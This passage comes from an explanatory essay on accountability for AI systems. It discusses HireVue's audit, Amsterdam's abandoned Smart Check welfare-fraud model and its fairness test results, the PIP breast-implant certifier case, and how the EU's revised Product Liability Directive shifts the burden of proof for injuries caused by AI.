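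HireVue said it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments because better language processing had made it unnecessary, but Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) attributed the decision partly to criticism. Some older models still used facial analysis when ORCAA wrote its report, because HireVue was removing it only as each model came up for annual review.

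According to Brookings, an auditor that wrongly clears a hiring tool shares no liability for discrimination unless it accepts that liability in its contract, and a rejected applicant who sues would often need data on many other candidates to prove discrimination.

### Amsterdam's welfare model, which failed its test

Amsterdam did better in that it found the problem itself and stopped. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real errors among them, and avoid bias. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and left out gender, nationality and age.

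It also did what many principles leave undone, and chose a definition of fairness. The share of people whom the model wrongly flagged, out of everyone in a group, should be the same for each group. The city reasoned that an investigation is a burden on someone who has done nothing wrong, and that groups should carry it equally. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

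| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (the city's test) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and to Dutch applicants by the fourth. By the city's own test, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training cases until most of the difference disappeared. In internal tests, the adjusted model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

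Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all supported the project by then. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, had persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that the model was out of proportion to the problem.

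In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed attention. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that parents did worse too, which the city hadn't tested for. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

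Some of the new bias may have been due to chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, a 22 percent gap would be 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The project's manager wanted another year of testing. But the model had also not outperformed the caseworkers, and further testing would have required the city to keep investigating real people.

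Amsterdam's pilot found problems that the earlier approvals had missed, which is a good argument for testing a system where people will use it. The city could also act on a bad result because it had decided in advance what the model had to achieve, it had measured how its caseworkers did, and a politician who answered to the council could end the project. A company that has already sold a product has less reason to publish such a test.

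The system was still unfair after the city stopped using the model, because it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Privacy law prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so it had to trust the city to run many of the calculations. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the official register of algorithms, marks the model as out of use but still includes the claims that it treats groups more equally than before and outperforms staff. The entry doesn't make clear why the city dropped it.

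### Who is left to answer

In the PIP case, each party could blame another. TÜV blamed PIP, and one of its lawyers suggested that people were pursuing TÜV because it was solvent. In its defence, TÜV cited ISO's rules for certifiers, which it read as requiring only periodic audits and sampling unless there were signs of trouble. The courts did not accept this defence, but women had to litigate for years to get that result.

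More parties could do the same with AI. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software misses tumours in patients with dark skin. The hospital may say it bought a CE-marked product, and the provider may say it followed the harmonised standard. The standards body may reply that the standard was voluntary and the Commission approved it. The notified body may say it checked the quality system and the file, and the authority may say it relied on the notified body. All of these statements could be true. A patient whose tumour was missed would have to work out which party is legally at fault, using documents those parties hold.

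A presumption of conformity gives a provider some protection, mainly against regulators, but not immunity. In a claim for damages, a judge usually has to decide something other than conformity, such as whether the company took reasonable care or whether the product was as safe as people could expect. Following a cited standard is good evidence of care, but a judge can still find that a careful company would have done more. The presumption also doesn't apply to matters the standard doesn't cover, or to a provider that departs from the standard, even if it holds a certificate.

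### What the new product liability rules add

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, shifts some of the burden of proof. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive makes that easier in several ways:

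- If the person presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the person shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the person may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

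The company can rebut each presumption. Following a standard may help most against the second, because a provider with a presumption of conformity is well placed to deny that it broke the AI Act. It would help less against the third. A company can escape liability if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, but this defence probably won't protect a company that merely followed a harmonised standard, since such standards are voluntary.

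The patient with the missed tumour could benefit from all this, but a job applicant mostly could not. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination as such. An applicant whom CV-sorting software unfairly rejects has to rely on equality law, under which the employer must disprove discrimination only after the applicant has established facts that suggest it, and those facts are hard to get. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people who sue over AI under fault-based rules, but abandoned it in 2025. The revised directive doesn't make certifiers liable, so a claim against a notified body will still depend on national law, as Schmitt's did.

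### Records that make blame possible

Audits and standards arguably help injured people more than they hinder them, because they produce evidence. TÜV lost largely because PIP's purchasing records showed that the approved gel was missing, and the audit records showed that TÜV's staff had been in the right department at the right time. Without a certification system, the women would have had only a bankrupt manufacturer to sue. Critics could likewise show that HireVue had overstated its audit because ORCAA had written down the audit's limits, and journalists could examine Amsterdam's model because the city had kept and shared its code and test results.

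But someone still has to obtain the records. In the PIP case, criminal investigators put the purchases and production figures together, but the police are unlikely to investigate a software company because its product ranks some applicants too low. The new right to disclosure will help in product liability cases, though it covers only evidence that the company has. A provider that never tested its software on patients with dark skin has no such test results to disclose. The AI Act's duties to test, document and keep logs could therefore be as useful to an injured patient's lawyer as to the regulator.
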